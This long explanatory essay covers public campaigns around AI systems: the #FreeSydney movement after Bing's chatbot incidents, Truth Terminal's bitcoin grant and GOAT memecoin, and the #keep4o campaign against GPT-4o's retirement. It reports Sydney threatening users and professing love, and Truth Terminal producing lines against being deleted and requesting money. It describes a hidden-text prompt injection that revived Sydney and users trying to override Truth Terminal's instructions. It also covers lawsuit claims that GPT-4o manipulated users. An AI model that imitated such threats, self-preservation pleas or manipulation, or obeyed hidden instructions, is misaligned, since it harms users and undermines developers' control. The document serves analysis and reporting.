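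Microsoft's figures also give some idea of how unusual the published conversations were. The company said that the vast majority of users found answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's was therefore among the longest. Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft also said most testers had responded positively. Microsoft had an interest in making the trouble look rare, and 1% of the conversations on a popular service can be a lot of conversations. None of these figures measures how often the chatbot threatened anyone or declared its love, and only Microsoft had the logs that could show this.

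The transcripts also don't show why the chatbot wrote what it did. Roose suggested that the model might have drawn on science fiction about an AI that seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies had made an unhinged answer more likely. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. Testing them would require running the same model many times with different versions of Roose's messages. Outsiders could not do this because Microsoft kept changing the product, and Thompson had already found that repeating a prompt did not reproduce the same behaviour.

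### "Free Sydney"

The new limits annoyed many users, and some objected on Sydney's behalf. PiunikaWeb (2023) collected #FreeSydney posts from Twitter and Reddit but did not count them. One user mourned that "She was a good Bing". Another reported that Sydney had written a story about feeling trapped just before the daily limit cut them off. A third called Sydney "lobotomized" but also complained that the change had ruined the product's usability. Document Journal (2023) quotes a fan who compared the restrictions to cutting off a toddler's legs as it tried to walk. In Laptop Mag's *Bing AI was the friend I always wanted*, a writer who had dreamed since childhood of having a robot best friend accused Microsoft of ruining the chatbot.

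It is hard to tell how much of this was sincere. People who demanded freedom for Sydney might have believed it was suffering, missed an entertaining toy, or wanted longer chats. Some did argue that it was sentient. Some of the sympathy may also have come from transcripts in which the chatbot seemed helpless. In *AI #1* (2023), a roundup of Sydney's conversations, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes one in which Sydney assumed it could remember earlier conversations, discovered it could not, and asked the user for help.

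The Change.org petition *#FreeSydney* (2023), which shows 1,661 supporters, is the only part of the campaign whose size was recorded. That is a small number for a product from one of the world's largest companies, and the petition seems at least half joking. It calls Sydney a "child like weirdo who has trouble following instructions". It also concedes that Microsoft's decision to gut Sydney was understandable, and asks only that the company preserve a version for the sake of internet and AI history. The petition dates from 15 February, two days before the cap on turns and a day before Roose's column appeared, so neither could have prompted it. Other people, worried about AI risk, petitioned Microsoft to shut the chatbot down.

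Document Journal suggested that the Free Sydney movement "may have worked", because Microsoft soon relaxed the caps. The timing is weak evidence.

Microsoft said when it introduced the caps that it would explore raising them. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* reports that the company later cited feedback from many users who wanted longer chats back, so users probably influenced the caps by asking for a more useful product. No evidence connects the change to sympathy for Sydney, and Microsoft did not restore the persona.

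Some people tried to bring Sydney back themselves. Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back with instructions in an invisible font colour. When Bing's chatbot read the page, the hidden text overrode Microsoft's instructions and the Sydney persona reappeared. In May 2023, Scott hinted that Microsoft might revive Sydney, according to OnMSFT's *Sydney, Microsoft’s infamously unpredictable chatbot, could make a comeback* (2023). Instead, in August 2024 the company removed the setting that still let users reach the original model.

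### How Sydney reached later models

By then, Sydney's words had spread far beyond Bing. Developers train language models on huge collections of public web pages, which can include published transcripts, news stories about them, forum arguments and parodies. A model trained on enough of this text can continue a conversation in Sydney's style without access to Microsoft's software, much as it can imitate a well-known fictional character. Copies of the transcripts make this more likely, such as the one on a philosophy site at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, which reposted Roose's column with the whole transcript.

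A chatbot that can search the web can find published conversations without new training. Some weeks after the limits came in, Gaitskill asked Bing whether it had read Roose's conversation with Sydney. It said yes, and that Sydney had told Roose it loved him and wanted him to leave his wife. She had mentioned neither detail. Bing probably found them by searching, since its built-in knowledge stopped in 2021, according to its leaked instructions. It discussed Sydney as a separate system and did not take on the persona.

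The clearest public example of a later model reproducing Sydney dates from 2 August 2024, when a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate Sydney and rant about Kevin Roose. Meta had trained this version to predict text but had not yet turned it into a helpful assistant. Meta had no part in building Sydney, so the model had almost certainly learned the character from public text. Nobody had to carry the persona over deliberately, as users of some later chatbots have done.

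Roose then wrote an article about his poor reputation among language models, saying that they saw him as a threat and assuring them that he came in peace. The Llama example supports the narrower claim that at least one model had learned to associate his name with Sydney's hostility. A model asked to write as Sydney would attack Roose as part of imitating the character, just as it would use too many emojis. One striking post also doesn't show how often models do this without prompting, or whether they learned it from the transcript itself or from the many articles about it, to which Roose has now added.

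## Truth Terminal: a bot's gift of bitcoin and the token it promoted

Meta's Llama seems to have picked up Sydney's manner by accident. In 2024 Andy Ayrey deliberately trained another Llama model, Truth Terminal, on conversations with a chatbot. Its posts on X attracted a gift of bitcoin and then a fortune in joke currencies. Public ledgers record these payments exactly, so what people gave is less in doubt than Lemoine's lawyer or the sincerity of the Free Sydney posts. It is harder to tell how much of what Truth Terminal did came from the model and how much came from Ayrey.

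### The Infinite Backrooms

Early in 2024 Ayrey began having long conversations with Anthropic's new model, Claude 3 Opus. *Slop World*, an article by Blake Dodge that draws on an interview with Ayrey, describes how Ayrey raised subjects such as consciousness and disappearing into the void, then gently pushed the model to go further. To free up his evenings, he set two copies of Claude talking to each other. He prompted one with ideas about self-awareness and had the other simulate a computer, which drew it away from its usual assistant manner.

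Ayrey put the conversations, eventually about 9,000, on a website called Infinite Backrooms. He told Dodge that about a third drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two models produced a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene image that people used to shock each other online in the early 2000s. Ayrey thought this was "quite a sticky meme" and wrote a paper about it, with Claude as co-author.

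The philosopher Lazar (2024) argues in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that researchers cause works like these only in a weak sense. That seems right about the wording of the goatse scriptures, which nobody dictated. But Ayrey wrote the prompts, picked this conversation out of thousands and publicized it, so he had much more to do with the religion's later fame than with the wording.

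Ayrey then tried to build a copy of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. He fine-tuned a Llama model on his own conversations with Claude. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the training text at just 500 megabytes. A mistake in Ayrey's code over-represented the moments when he had said something that Claude refused to go along with, so the new model learned mainly from his provocations. According to Dodge, Ayrey had wanted the model to capture his earnest, curious side but got an attention-seeking teenage version of himself. When he first ran the model, it produced lines about not wanting him to delete it and feeling sad when he turned it off.

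Ayrey gave the model an account on X in June or July 2024 (reports differ). According to Dodge, he did so to let it "plead its case to the world", which would make an appeal for public support part of the project from the start. Ayrey also supplied the account's favourite subject, goatse. Truth Terminal began posting about it after he shared his paper with the model, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*.

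The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey influenced which ones the public saw. Lazar reports that it received a limited stream of other people's posts and messages, and that Ayrey chose which posts it would reply to and filtered out racism. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected "branches", having the model produce alternative continuations and following the ones he found most novel. He also told reporters that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture. That figure understates his role, because he did most of his choosing before anything was posted. He told Dodge that he did not let Truth Terminal tweet some other material.

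### Andreessen's $50,000

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among the account's first few dozen followers. On 8 July 2024 he posted "FREE @truth_terminal". The account posted that the two were discussing whether he would buy the bot and release it, and Andreessen asked whether a grant would be acceptable instead.

According to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion*, the account's reply listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also proposed a stipend for its creator as "a token of appreciation", then posted a bitcoin address. Andreessen sent it 0.86643115 bitcoin, worth about $50,000, on 9 July. The account had responded to his offer by posting that it was "OK with making money" as long as it could go on making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about goatse.

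The model had no wallet until Ayrey created one. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets, and saw no sign of how the model could be using the money, if it was. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men were playing up a good story for social media. Andreessen's description partly supports this. That October he called the payment a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to Truth Terminal "and its creator", and said he had meant it to support independent AI research.

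Nevertheless, the model's output included an itemized request for money, and Andreessen then paid roughly the total requested. He had brought up the grant himself, so the list may have affected the amount more than the decision to give. Nobody outside the project knows how many versions of the list the model produced, or whether Ayrey preferred the one with a stipend for him.

### A stranger launches GOAT

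The idea of a Truth Terminal currency existed well before anyone created one. In an Infinite Backrooms conversation that Ettinger quotes, the bot introduced itself as having 8,500 followers and a new $50,000 grant, and listed "token launch to get $5MM" among its goals, along with recursive self-improvement and planting forests. The bot had 63,400 followers by mid-October, so the conversation probably took place some months earlier. Lazar notes that Ayrey had also signalled in August that he intended to do something similar.

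In the end, somebody else created the token. It was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or an image with no business behind it. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that looked for popular memes and promoted new coins based on them. They had already promoted a coin in honour of another AI account, Fi, without much success. Truth Terminal had an exchange with Fi, and it had been posting about a new species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus", which it said it would keep doing until the creature existed.

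On 10 October 2024 someone used Pump.fun, a website for launching memecoins, to create Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by a username. Somebody offered to send Truth Terminal some of the new coins and asked for a wallet address. The bot posted one and also endorsed GOAT. The price jumped, and grateful holders sent the wallet more tokens. Ayrey explained on X that the bot "didn't actually make it", and that someone else had created the coin and tagged the account, "which then endorsed it".

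The model therefore supplied the coin's name and the text of the endorsement. A stranger created the coin, traders bought it, and some of them sent part of their holdings to a wallet Ayrey managed. The least certain part is how independently the model endorsed the coin. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", but Ayrey monitored the account and decided which posts it answered, so he at least let the endorsement go out and stay up.

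### The AI millionaire story

The following Tuesday, 15 October, an X account that shares alarming news about AI posted that Andreessen had paid to help an AI agent "escape into the wild", and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in value by the end of the day, as people misread the post and repeated that the bot had created the coin. On 20 October the price reached $0.52, which made the roughly 1.93 million GOAT in Truth Terminal's wallet worth $1 million. Headlines called the bot the first AI millionaire.

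Andreessen said that he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none of it. A week later his firm published a podcast episode about Truth Terminal (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), whose summary described an "autonomous chatbot" that produced its content independently. The summary attributed GOAT to an anonymous developer but also said that the gift had sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. The firm was therefore promoting the legend that made the coin valuable, although Andreessen could truthfully deny any part in the coin itself.

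Ayrey was more careful. He said the bot was only partly autonomous and told Agnew he was "unclear on where the agent is". He thought it might be the model, the ideas that people had felt an urge to turn into coins, or the whole arrangement in which he chose among the model's outputs. Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent" because he consulted the model and then acted for it. Protos points out that he could also change its code or shut it down whenever he liked.

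The model's practical limits became obvious when the project tried to set up a website for GOAT. According to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*, Ayrey said that the bot had created the site and helped register its address. But the registration needed his security codes, and a person had to fix a technical fault with the registrar. Before anyone fixed it, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors.

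The public also learned to influence the bot. Dodge reports that it once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Other people tried to trick it into sending them its money with instructions meant to override its own. Lazar notes that this could not work, because only Ayrey could send anything. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto traders.

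### Paper wealth and cash

The bot's fortune was an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens in its wallet by the latest price. Market capitalization is the same calculation for every token in existence. The blog amistrongeryet uses an imaginary currency called Stevecoin to show how misleading this calculation can be. The inventor issues 150,000,001 coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar. The market price is now $1, so the inventor's remaining coins are worth $150 million on paper, but nobody would pay anything like that for them.

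GOAT had real buyers, but a large seller would still have received less than the listed price. Many tokens trade through an automated pool, which holds a stock of tokens and a stock of dollars. In the simplest design, software sets the price so that multiplying the number of tokens by the number of dollars always gives the same result. Suppose the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, so the price is y/x, and somebody sells it d tokens. The pool now has x + d tokens, and to keep the product unchanged it must have only xy/(x + d) dollars. Ignoring fees, the seller receives the difference:

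y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d)

In an example with invented numbers, a pool holds 10 million tokens, priced at 50 cents each, and $5 million. A holder's 2 million tokens appear to be worth $1 million. Selling them all brings in $5 million × 2/12, or about $833,000, and lowers the price to about 35 cents for everyone else. Sellers can never take out more than the $5 million in the pool, however many tokens they sell.

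GOAT's price kept rising for four weeks after the millionaire headlines, then lost over 99% of its value. The table's prices come from Lazar, CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*, MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart* (2025) and Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price*. The last two columns show each price multiplied by the roughly 1 billion tokens in existence and by the 1.93 million tokens that made the bot a millionaire.

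| Date | Price of one GOAT | All GOAT, on paper | 1.93 million GOAT, on paper | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 (low) | $0.0000195 | $19,500 | $38 | CoinMarketCap |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $520 million | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| 4 September 2025 | $0.0788 | $79 million | $152,000 | MarketBeat |
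| 24 November 2026 | $0.0102 | $10 million | $20,000 | Solana Compass |

Even the $10 million that remained in November 2026 was mostly theoretical. Solana Compass counted only about $523,000 in the pools where GOAT traded, and about $52,000 of trading in a day. If all holders had sold to those pools at once, they would have received at most about 5% of the paper value. Some could have sold on conventional exchanges, which also list GOAT, but a rush to sell would have pushed the price down there too.

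Memecoins in general did terribly, so the token's fall does not show that the bot lost its appeal. Roberts (2026) lists three well-known ones that had lost between 91% and 99% of their value, including one named after Donald Trump.

Paper value overstated some of the bot's holdings much more than others. In late October 2024, Lazar thought GOAT was traded widely enough that the bot could sell its share and keep a good part of the value. Most of the other tokens in its wallet were not. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports that by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of memecoin, worth $43 million on paper. A single donated token, BORI, accounted for over $25 million of that. Selling most of these tokens would have essentially destroyed their value. Many had been sent as advertising by people who hoped a link with Truth Terminal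 would raise the price.

The bot's holding of Fartcoin was probably worth far more in cash. In an Infinite Backrooms conversation, Truth Terminal had listed ways to raise money, and its favourite was a coin of that name. Unknown traders found the conversation and launched the coin, which reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. That month Ayrey sold 15 million of the bot's Fartcoin privately to avoid crashing the market. At the price then, about $1.45, they would have been worth nearly $22 million on paper, but Vasileva does not report what the buyer paid. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, says Ayrey sold on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". The sale presumably brought the project a substantial sum, so at least part of the fortune was real.

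Ayrey planned to keep the bot's GOAT, by then about 5 million tokens, or 0.5% of the supply. If he kept them, they were worth about $51,000 on paper in November 2026, almost exactly what Andreessen had given.

### Who holds the money

Ayrey was the bot's custodian from the beginning. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which he said its wallet was "managed by me" and that he would transfer it to a legal entity such as a trust. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the funds could move only if Ayrey and other members of a council approved.

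In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation so that the bot could enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. According to Dodge, Ayrey was at least "committed to the bit" of treating it as a sovereign entity. He also had a practical reason, as Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an enormous tax bill, which might be based on paper values he could never turn into cash.

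These arrangements have not made the bot an owner in its own right. Late in 2026 the project's official wiki still listed its "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term goal. The law may eventually offer something closer to what Ayrey wants. In July 2026 Delaware's Secretary of State and the company Norm Ai proposed a new kind of legal entity for AI agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*).

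Dodge reports that Truth Terminal repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. The offer was odd because the model has never been able to spend the money or stop him from spending it.

### What the ledgers prove

A cryptocurrency's public ledger, stored on thousands of computers, lists the time and amount of every transfer and the addresses that sent and received the money. Readers can use it to confirm Andreessen's payment to eight decimal places and see that most of the bitcoin later went to other addresses. DL News wrote that someone had created GOAT in the same week as the viral post, but CoinMarketCap's dated price history goes back to 10 October, the week before.

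The ledger records transfers but not the reasons for them, so a fan's gift looks the same as a promoter's bribe. It is also hard for outsiders to tell how many people own GOAT, because one person can have many wallets and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens in a single wallet. In November 2026, 77,032 wallets held GOAT, and the ten largest held 48% of all the tokens.

The ledger also does not record who wrote a given post on X. The best evidence for that would be Ayrey's complete logs, including the drafts he rejected. They would show whether the model repeatedly produced requests for money and praise for GOAT, or did so once and Ayrey noticed and chose to post it.

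### Why people paid

Ayrey is the best example of someone the model itself persuaded. He told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He has since spent years managing its money, arranging its legal affairs and defending it from hackers. But he had other reasons too. The bot made him famous, and by late October 2024 he reported holding 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth over $800,000 on paper. He said he had deliberately kept his investment low, and Blockworks quotes him as saying he was "not a crypto person at all".

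Andreessen looks more like an amused patron than someone who believed he was rescuing the bot. He joined in the joke about freeing it before he gave it anything, and $50,000 is a small sum to a billionaire. He may well have wanted to support Ayrey's research too, and the model's jokes and list of needs probably helped persuade him.

Most of the traders were probably betting on the story of the first AI millionaire. Lazar describes how GOAT's price plunged after somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts and wrongly concluded that a human had written it. The price then recovered. Traders betting on the story had a strong reason to sell if a human was writing the posts, while fans would have had little reason to, because the posts were just as funny as before.

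Traders also bought a token that Truth Terminal had never mentioned. In late October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake Infinite Backrooms coin. Protos says they took in $400,000, while Solana Compass cites about $600,000. Some people doubted that the account had been hacked.

Other projects raised money by claiming that an AI was in charge. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* describes ai16z, a fund that was marketed as AI-run although humans operated it. Its name was a play on that of Andreessen's firm. The creator of Arok VC, another supposedly AI-run fund, said it had raised $1 million through social media, according to Computing's *AI VC becomes millionaire without human intervention, creator claims*. Neither fund had Truth Terminal's jokes or its religion, so the promise of an AI that makes money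 seems to have been attractive in itself.

The model's words still made some difference. They gave GOAT its name, and the price rose when the account endorsed it, while the coin in honour of Fi never caught on. With Fartcoin, strangers read the model's fundraising idea and carried it out. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger wrote that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone", and nothing in the record contradicts this. The model's list of goals included a token launch, but listing that goal is not the same as planning to get a stranger to launch one.

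GOAT also gave its buyers a reason to promote the bot. Ayrey observed that a coin creates "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide", because holders gain when more people hear of it. Lemoine lost his job by speaking up for LaMDA, but GOAT holders could hope to profit by talking about Truth Terminal, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of loyalty to the bot.

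## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Unlike GOAT's holders, the people who defended GPT-4o had no prospect of making money from it, and many were paying OpenAI for access. They petitioned, posted and protested for more than a year, first to get the model back and later just to stop OpenAI from deleting it.

Users had plenty of time to grow attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that only the original ChatGPT model may have been the default for longer. OpenAI had also encouraged people to think of GPT-4o as a companion. In the launch demonstration it laughed at jokes, and when a researcher deliberately breathed too hard, it suggested slowing down. That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love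 with an AI's voice. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology publication QbitAI, describes both the demonstration and the post.

### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, the presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users joined a question-and-answer session that Altman was holding on Reddit, complained that GPT-5 was dumber and asked for GPT-4o back. Altman soon agreed to let ChatGPT Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o, and it returned within days. He added that OpenAI would watch how much people used the older models before deciding how long to keep them.

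The following January, OpenAI (2026) attributed this reversal to feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who wanted more time to move certain kinds of work, such as coming up with creative ideas, to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. This is unusually good evidence that supporters changed a company's decision, because the company gave their complaints as the reason. Microsoft, by contrast, never gave sympathy for Sydney as a reason for relaxing its limits on Bing. OpenAI's explanation doesn't show how many of the complaints came from people attached to GPT-4o and how many from people who had work to finish.

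### The dispute over switching

In September the argument shifted from whether subscribers could select GPT-4o to whether they got it when they did. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would use a router, software that decides which model answers a message. The router could send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Late that month, users noticed that the replies in some of their GPT-4o chats had changed. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might "switch mid-chat" when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics.

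Turley described the switching as a safety measure. For people who valued GPT-4o's warmth, it meant losing the model in the conversations where they most wanted it. Campaigners started another petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o, but the switching continued. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) alleges that the router reacted to any personal language, not just signs of distress, and cites a technical analysis without naming who carried it out.

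The press release also quotes Altman as promising "plenty of advance notice" of any future retirement, and as saying on a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. In November OpenAI told developers that it would remove one version of the model from its API, the programming interface they use to access models outside ChatGPT. A spokesperson stressed that this timeline applied only to the API, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

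About ten weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT as well. Campaigners called the earlier assurances a calculated deception to keep people subscribing over the holidays. The record doesn't prove that, because OpenAI could have had no plan in October and made one by January. But it gave users only 15 days' notice after promising plenty.

### Retirement from ChatGPT

OpenAI published its notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models had the warmth and creative ability users had asked for, along with settings to adjust them. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. The notice does not give emotional reliance or any other safety problem as a reason.

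An older petition, which QbitAI dates to April 2025, soon passed 20,000 signatures. People posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and flooded the comments on one of Altman's livestreams. Others tried to build their own substitutes, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore the model, release a copy to the public and apologize. Supporters threatened to cancel their subscriptions together if the company did not comply by the end of 12 February. OpenAI did not comply, and only the company knows how many people cancelled.

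Some of the campaign's accusations were much weaker than others. Its press release links the retirement date to Senator Elizabeth Warren's 13 February deadline for OpenAI to provide financial information, but offers no evidence beyond the matching dates. A more interesting claim is that, after the announcement, OpenAI gave GPT-4o hidden instructions to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is true, the company was using people's trust in GPT-4o to move them to its replacement.

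GPT-4o remained available to some users after the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Developers could still use it through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024 and lacked OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT's GPT-4o, so even people who paid for API access could not get exactly the model they had used in ChatGPT.

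On 28 February just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. QbitAI reports that they held signs, brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. TechRadar's *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o but some users still refuse to let it die* reports that supporters paid in May to show a birthday video for the model on a screen in Times Square. Most of them could no longer use GPT-4o by then.

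### From "bring it back" to "don't delete it"

As the chance of restoring GPT-4o faded, campaigners began asking for its weights, the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission, so OpenAI could never withdraw it again.

The petition *Save GPT-4o*, created on 1 February 2026, called for OpenAI to publish the weights under a licence for non-commercial research. It also asked for affordable access for individuals and a simple interface for people who cannot code. At the end of July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial use. The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. Those ratings date from August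 2024, before the March 2025 version existed. They also don't cover the effects of long, intimate conversations on users, which were OpenAI's main stated worry about the model. Anyone running a public copy could leave out the router and any other safeguard.

The coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise publicly not to delete the weights if it was not ready to decide about releasing them. On 7 October a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under it, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, and complained that OpenAI was retiring the model as outdated while considering it valuable enough to lock away forever. A company could reasonably believe both, since an old model's weights might still be useful to a competitor.

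According to QbitAI, OpenAI had not responded to these later requests by 11 October, so the return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is the only demand about the model that it clearly met. OpenAI says the same complaints also shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but many campaigners did not see that as a concession. The #keep4o movement described GPT-5.1 as colder than GPT-4o.

The August protest probably had advantages over later ones. OpenAI had taken away the default model overnight, which affected everyone, and the company could easily restore it as an option for subscribers. By February most users had moved on, and OpenAI could point to newer models that it had adjusted in response to complaints.

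Access through the API is also ending. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the earliest version, whose name includes the model's launch date. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the two remaining standard versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and it mentions no such concern about GPT-4o. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum contains a complaint that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after January, but OpenAI does not promise this.

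### How many people wanted it?

OpenAI did not publish the number of people behind its figure of 0.1% of users. TinyFish, a news aggregator, estimated it at "roughly 800,000 people", which is 0.1% of the roughly 800 million users the campaign said ChatGPT had. That estimate is correct only if OpenAI also divided by 800 million. If 800 million was the number of weekly users and OpenAI divided by the smaller number of daily users, fewer than 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day.

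Campaigners objected that most of the people in the total could not have chosen GPT-4o. After August 2025, it was available only on paid plans, and most people used ChatGPT for free. If N people use ChatGPT on a given day and E of them can select GPT-4o, the share of eligible people who choose it is

0.001 × N / E

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N is 500 million and E is 25 million. If 0.1% of all users choose GPT-4o, that is 500,000 people, or 2% of those who had the choice. The campaign was right that OpenAI's percentage made GPT-4o's supporters look rarer than they were among paying customers. But it did not really dispute the count, since its own press release refers to "hundreds of thousands of paying subscribers".

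OpenAI's figure could understate demand for GPT-4o in two other ways. Campaigners wrote in *Save GPT-4o* that ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5 models, so they had to switch back by hand. Some people who mildly preferred GPT-4o presumably stopped switching back. A daily figure also misses many occasional users, because somebody who opened GPT-4o once a week would be counted on only one day in seven.

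Counts of campaigners are much smaller:

| Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23,930 | Signatures to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API, April 2025 to 11 October 2026 | QbitAI |
| 472 | Signatures to release its weights for research, February to 11 October 2026 | QbitAI |
| Just over 30 | People at the vigil on 28 February 2026 | QbitAI |

The main petition has about 14 times as many signatures as the one for Sydney, but they equal only 3% of the disputed 800,000. Anyone could sign in a minute, including people who had never paid for ChatGPT, and many of the model's regular users may never have heard of the petition. Far fewer people signed the petition to release the weights, perhaps because most signers of the main petition wanted the familiar service rather than a huge file they couldn't run, or because the second petition got less publicity.

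None of these figures measures attachment. OpenAI's 0.1% includes both people who liked how GPT-4o drafted emails and people who considered it a partner. The figures do show that the group was a tiny share of ChatGPT's users but large enough to organize and keep going for over a year.

### Support or reliance

Many users said GPT-4o had helped them. Some sent it long messages late at night when they were upset, and liked not having to worry about being a nuisance. QbitAI cites a Forbes report that some autistic users took its loss especially hard, because they had used it to sort out their feelings and organize what they wanted to express. In its press release, the #keep4o movement called the model a "cognitive bridge" for such people. The campaign also collected more than 1,070 testimonials, including some from a doctoral student preparing for an exam and a musician who had started writing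 again after an accident.

Campaigners also surveyed 604 people. Three-quarters said GPT-4o had increased their human connections, and only 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used it for accessibility, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. Because the campaign ran the survey, people whom GPT-4o had harmed or bored were unlikely to answer it, and the therapists' views were reported by users rather than by the therapists. The press release also compares users' reported improvement with the effect of antidepressants, but that comparison would need a group of similar people who had not used GPT-4o.

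The campaign's later case for restoration, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, cites 645 survey respondents and more than 1,300 testimonies. More answers from the same kind of volunteer do not make the sample representative. The testimonies are still good evidence that some people found GPT-4o valuable. Somebody who writes better or feels less alone with a chatbot's help has gained something, whatever the average effect is.

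OpenAI considered this warmth a risk. It had already withdrawn the sycophantic update of April 2025. Wu recounts that in a later discussion of ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In a February 2026 interview, Altman said relationships between people and AI were no longer an abstract concern. Campaigners replied that OpenAI had sold GPT-4o as a companion and was now treating its customers' affection as an illness. They had a point about the marketing, but a company can promote a feature and later discover that it is harmful.

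Support and reliance are hard to tell apart from outside. Talking to GPT-4o every night for a year could comfort someone and help them cope, or it could replace friends and treatment they need. To find out which, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the model. Neither the campaign's survey nor OpenAI's retirement notice includes such a comparison.

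The most serious claims against GPT-4o are in lawsuits. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven more suits together, which alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. To prove this, the plaintiffs would have to show what the model's words added to troubles a person may already have had. The plaintiffs and the campaigners agree that conversations with GPT-4o could affect people deeply.

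Relations between OpenAI's staff and the campaigners were poor. On 6 November 2025 an employee who posts on X as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". An aligned model, roughly, is one that behaves as its developers intend and does not harm its users. Roon later deleted the post, but Wu found a copy from the time and confirmed that roon worked at OpenAI using a list of signatories who had to verify their employer. The #keep4o movement says that roon was addressing a user in distress. It also reports that another employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day the model was retired.

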